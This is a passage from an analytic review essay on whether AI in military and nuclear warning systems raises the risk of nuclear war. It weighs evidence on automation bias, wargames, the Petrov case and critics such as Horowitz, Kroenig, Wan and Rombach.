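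Senior officers' trust also seems to depend on the particular system. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey measured the officers' attitudes, which may differ from what they would do if a warning appeared on the screen.

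These results count against the assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a machine recommends. They are less reassuring about nuclear warning, where a system might work correctly for years before its first serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. The aircraft experiments gave participants no time to develop that kind of trust. They also couldn't measure failures to act when a machine gives no alert. In nuclear warning, such a failure could mean missing a real attack.

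### From a survey to a leader with minutes

The Estonia surveys are relevant to real decisions despite their unhurried setting, because NATO leaders would probably have hours or days to decide whether to intervene. Public opinion could also influence those leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. But their own surveys found a difference between the two groups on the central question of whether automation makes a threat more believable. MPs are closer to power than the public, but few are nuclear experts, and a prime minister would also have secret intelligence and allies to consult.

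The findings on automation bias are harder to apply to a president facing a missile warning. Respondents in the aircraft task were under severe time pressure but had almost nothing at stake, and they could compare each picture with a guide. A president can't inspect a missile track in the same way, and usually has to rely on officers who have already interpreted it.

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to recreate more of that pressure in virtual reality. In 2021 they observed Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in a simulation where the president has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. As in a wargame, though, the participants knew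 the missiles weren't real. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) contains transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews.

The way researchers present the options also affects what people choose. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes experiments in which many people chose not to launch when that option was explicit, but most chose some form of retaliation when it was missing, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. Software that lists a president's options could therefore influence the decision by omitting some, as well as by how the listed options compare. Training the president to question the software's recommendations might not help, because the missing option would not be among them.

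## Have the dangers of automation been overstated?

Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons is pessimistic. Herbert Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and got several hundred results. He judged the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems to be negative, and thought the pessimism had some basis. But the search was rough, and Lin excluded anything from the American military or about arms control, which probably removed many of the optimists.

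Critics think much of the danger is exaggerated. They object that wars come from politics, that the idea of a computer launching missiles distracts from more likely dangers, and that analysts ignore how the technology could improve safety. They also complain that analysts get their fears from films and lump unrelated technologies together.

### "Skynet" as a test case

Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, looks like an easy target. Its chapter on nuclear command takes its title from Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and includes a still from *WarGames*. (According to the caption, no Pentagon plan resembles the film.)

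The argument is mostly about software that sorts data and gives advice. The Pentagon was building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), to collect data from every branch of the armed forces, identify targets and recommend weapons. In a September 2020 test, software for the network interpreted sensor data, picked a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.

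JADC2 was mainly for conventional war. But General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that nuclear command would use significant elements of it, though some parts would stay separate. Klare fears that in a crisis, data about conventional fighting could pass automatically into nuclear warning systems and make an attack look more likely.

Klare also worries about automation bias, hacking and the lack of data from real nuclear wars. The most dramatic scenario is Paul Scharre's "flash war", named after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about ten per cent in minutes. Rival warning systems might misread each other's precautions and order preparations for retaliation, each move prompting another. Only this part of Klare's case would depend on computers having some power to give orders.

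### Who starts a war?

*The Myth of Accidental Wars* (Pottinger and Turpin, 2024) quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that no war is unintended. CNAS (2024) likewise stresses that leaders decide whether to escalate, and gives two examples of restraint. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither attack started a full-scale war at the time.

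But Blainey added that a war's "length and bloodiness" are often unintended, and most of the nuclear risk comes from such unintended escalation. A government might choose to fight a conventional war over Taiwan without intending it to turn nuclear. Restraint also takes careful thought, as CNAS says, and that requires time, which a president facing a missile warning may not have.

Horowitz objects more specifically that many warnings assume armed forces will act against their own interests. Leaders dislike limiting their options in a crisis, and officers want weapons that work. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said that the new B-21 would have a crew, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz concedes that Russia's Poseidon drone is a large exception.

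Horowitz's earlier work also gives a reason to worry. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk on how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence by speeding up operations and reducing human control. He published an article with the same main title in 2019, and in 2026 he cited it when explaining how AI might push a country towards launch on warning. The country might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. People would still choose this dangerous policy, but they would do so because the speed of the other side's forces made it look sensible.

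Kroenig (2021) argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* that which countries get the technology matters most. He complains that analysts treat states as interchangeable and rarely name them. The United States and its allies benefit from the present international order, so he expects them to use new weapons to defend it. Russia and China want to change that order, and a new advantage might tempt one of them to invade a neighbour, which could draw in the United States and lead to nuclear war. By one count he cites, Moscow started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents.

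Kroenig also calls "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a state that fears for its weapons has many options besides starting a nuclear war. The cyber wargame by Schneider and colleagues supports him on this point, since no team gave that fear as a reason for a nuclear attack.

The same game counts against his distinction between the two kinds of country. Every team was defending the existing order against a neighbour's aggression, yet some of the teams that had the new cyber weapon used nuclear weapons.

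A rival may not share Kroenig's view of American intentions. Chinese planners already worry about American sensors and precise missiles. Kroenig himself counts rapid shifts in the balance of power among the causes of war, and a country that expects to fall behind may see a reason to fight early. His recommendation that democracies keep a technological lead and deny military technology to Russia and China could therefore create some of the danger he wants to avoid.

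For false alarms, the owner's aims may hardly matter. The rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 came from Norway and carried scientific instruments.

The political objection is right about how most crises begin, and Talmadge's Cold War cases support it. But it is a weak objection to the idea of amplification, which assumes that a dispute or false alarm already exists. Johnson, one of the more worried analysts, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI alone was unlikely to be a strategic game changer and would reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons. Klare, too, describes new weapons as part of an existing struggle between great powers, and thinks none of those powers is likely to start a nuclear exchange with a main rival.

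Kroenig calls the threat "more pervasive than previously understood" because any technology that shifts the military balance in Eastern Europe or Asia could lead to nuclear war, even if it has no direct effect on nuclear forces.

### A distraction from likelier dangers

Christopher Ford writes for New Paradigms Forum that when most people think about AI and nuclear weapons, they first ask whether leaders will let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. On a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating said people should worry more about the nuclear weapons than about the AI. He thinks the political and technological tools that have prevented nuclear war for 80 years can still work.

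Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, argues in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* that work on nuclear weapons and new technologies has been "narrowly focused", notably on AI in nuclear command. He considers the entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions "arguably more concerning". He thinks international talks make this worse because diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, cyber operations and space separately. Wan accepts that AI in nuclear command is an important topic, and he doesn't call a machine-launched war a remote possibility.

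Recent wars support him. Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and warning radars, and India's strike on Nur Khan air base, all hit or came close to nuclear systems during conventional fighting. None is known to have involved AI in a nuclear command system, but outsiders would have had trouble detecting it, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than the attacks themselves.

Automated launch also has very few defenders. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but even he thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Automated launch may still deserve some attention, because the surveys about Estonia suggest that an automated threat could have some effect.

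The best reply to Wan is that AI can contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything. Shanahan wants nuclear-armed states to examine AI throughout the systems that inform their leaders, including conventional sensors and intelligence networks. He fears that tools such as the image-recognition software in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, could give leaders false confidence in what they know. Slovic and Lin's argument about psychic numbing also applies to software that only advises.

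This reply also weakens the contrast between entanglement and AI in nuclear command. A network like JADC2 involves both if it carries conventional and nuclear data and uses AI to interpret them. Klare's chapter centres on this connection, although its title may suggest otherwise, and Klare discusses entanglement elsewhere in the report. Wan's complaint therefore applies more to films, news coverage and promises about who decides to launch nuclear weapons than to Klare.

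### The missing benefits

War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk, if governments use it properly, by improving the detection of attacks and helping retaliatory forces survive. *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, similarly argues that AI can strengthen nuclear stability.

Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, extends the optimistic case to cyber weapons, hypersonic gliders, armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons. Nelson considers whether each technology favours defence over attack, and how far it allows states to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage and rivals can recognise defensive weapons, a state can protect itself without frightening them. Nelson concludes that all four technologies could contribute to stability, especially if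 arms control limits the qualities of weapons instead of their numbers.

Limiting drones' range, to 50 kilometres for example, might let a country defend its border without threatening missile bases far inside the other country, but only if the drones are launched from its own side. In the 2025 raid, trucks carried the drones close to Russia's bomber bases, so inspectors could have measured their range correctly and still missed the danger.

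Horowitz also identifies a benefit for countries with few nuclear weapons. An uncrewed submarine or aircraft might stay away from its vulnerable base for months, which would make retaliation more certain and reduce the pressure to launch early. Most governments would want such a vehicle only if they were confident they could keep control of it.

There is some evidence that automation has benefits, but it is about as limited as the evidence of harm. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that drones can reduce the pressure to retaliate, and Barrett and colleagues' model suggests that faster checking would leave fewer alarms unresolved, as long as the checks remain sound.

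The critics are most convincing when they object that the analysis is one-sided. A technology amplifies nuclear risk only if its harmful effects outweigh its helpful ones, and many writers examine only the harmful ones. Klare does this openly. The report's preface explains that official enthusiasm for military AI has had plenty of attention, so the report concentrates on the likely downsides. The chapter does describe how AI might help overloaded commanders, but it presents this as the advocates' case and doesn't estimate whether the gains might exceed the dangers, so readers can't tell from it whether automation would raise the total risk.

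### Old stories and bundled technologies

In an essay in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS, Philipp Rombach examines the stories that experts tell about AI. Rombach, formerly a researcher at the Livermore laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, discusses *WarGames*, the Soviet "Dead Hand", Stanislav Petrov's false alarm and the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003. He argues that experts repeat the same few examples until every discussion starts from them, and so make too little allowance for how much the technology has changed.

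He points out that *WarGames* is an odd choice as a warning about AI, because its computer learns that nobody can win a nuclear war and stops. It was a better warning about hacking. President Reagan asked whether the plot was realistic, and a week later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the problem was "much worse than you think". The film had led officials to a real weakness, which is a fair defence of using fiction as a warning.

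Rombach's reading of the Petrov case matters more, because so many warnings about automation rely on that case. He thinks software that combined the satellite's infrared data with the view from its optical telescope, which showed no missiles, might also have concluded that the alarm was false. He adds that people acting without AI have made terrible mistakes, and lists five airliners shot down through human error between 1983 and 2020.

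Rombach argues persuasively that the case doesn't prove machines would have done worse, but it doesn't prove they would have done better either. Whether newer software would have rejected the warning depends on how much weight its designers gave the telescope. Airliners also pose a different problem from missile attacks, because air-defence crews see thousands of ordinary flights and can learn from them.

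Klare makes one of the mistakes that Rombach describes. After telling the Petrov story, Klare says that machines are incapable of doubts like Petrov's. But a program can report low confidence in a warning, and its designers can make it wait for a second sensor. Klare is more careful about the "Dead Hand", describing a system that would alert officers who already had authority to retaliate. Klare also repeats claims that the system now uses AI, but attributes them to Russian media. Rombach calls these claims unverified. He grants that most scholars describe the system correctly, and he doesn't cite Klare.

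Critics also object that forecasts bundle technologies together. Ellison and colleagues say that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the risks of emerging technologies as a group, though they do find specific threats, including to retaliatory forces. In a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz objects to sweeping claims, such as that AI will be a disaster for international security. The Livermore review had made the related point that the technologies are maturing at different speeds.

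Kroenig, one of the sceptics, groups very different technologies together. His article puts hypersonic missiles, which Russia and China had already deployed, alongside brain implants for soldiers and beagles genetically engineered to have extra muscle. He also imagines a war that combines mass-produced drones, AI, cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and directed-energy weapons. Klare mostly gives each technology its own chapter before considering them together.

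Analysts can reasonably assess the combined risk of technologies that all exist at the time in question, as in the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025. But they are mistaken to add up the risks of technologies that may arrive decades apart and treat the total as a present danger.

### What better AI changes

Several arguments on both sides assumed that AI would remain poor at certain tasks. Horowitz's 2026 article illustrates the uncertainty with a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research. AI was proving major theorems by 2026. Such progress weakens some arguments about nuclear risk but not others.

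| Argument | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|
| Armed forces won't use AI for warning because they can't trust it | Weaker, since better test results make it easier to trust |
| Finding mobile launchers takes too long | Weaker for searching images, but missiles still need time to arrive |
| AI could reduce false alarms | Stronger, provided that independent checks remain |
| Machines can't judge context or express doubt | Weaker, though their judgement may be unreliable |
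| Software has no real nuclear attacks to learn from | Mostly unchanged |
| Leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons | Unchanged |
| Political disputes start wars | Unchanged |

The argument that moving launchers are hard to hit is partly out of date. Horowitz points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough, because it can move before a weapon arrives. Suppose it travels at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need an hour to find it in a satellite image, and a missile then takes half an hour to reach it. By then the launcher could be up to 60 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI finds it instantly, the distance falls to 20 kilometres and the area to about 1,260 square kilometres. That area is nine times smaller, but still far more than one warhead could cover. To hit the launcher with one warhead, the attacker would also need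 to keep watching it and redirect the missile in flight.

Horowitz accepts that AI-based tracking would become a greater threat to retaliatory forces if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expected. AI has advanced very quickly, so this part of the sceptical case is weaker than it was when researchers answered the 2017 survey. But progress in AI doesn't automatically improve batteries, underwater communications or the speed of missiles. These limits still matter a great deal for submarines, because the small underwater drones that might follow them have little power and can't easily report what they find.

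Klare's claim that machines can't judge context is also less convincing now. He asks how a computer could tell whether enemy troops were preparing to attack or rotating. A modern language model can consider the political situation and give reasons for either answer. But Jensen and colleagues found that a model's advice in a nuclear crisis often changed when they repeated the question, so an officer would have good reason not to rely on a single answer.

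The shortage of training data is harder to overcome. Russia has decades of sensor records of sunlight, clouds and other natural causes of false alarms, and Rombach suggests using these to train warning software. Every missile test adds examples of real launches. But none of these data include a nuclear attack, in which the enemy might try to look harmless.

Proof can sometimes give more assurance than testing. In the same CSIS collection, Andrew Fishberg writes that for certain kinds of AI problem, it is becoming possible to prove that a system will never fail under standard operating conditions. Such proofs would answer part of Klare's fear of unexplained malfunctions, but they would not cover a nuclear crisis in which conditions were no longer standard.

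Better AI could also either reduce or increase the danger from decision support. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a program that still has serious faults. Very capable software would have fewer faults, but its reliability could increase automation bias. Horowitz suggests that it might therefore be useful to trust missile-warning software slightly less than it deserves. Armed forces would have to maintain that distrust through years in which the software was consistently right.
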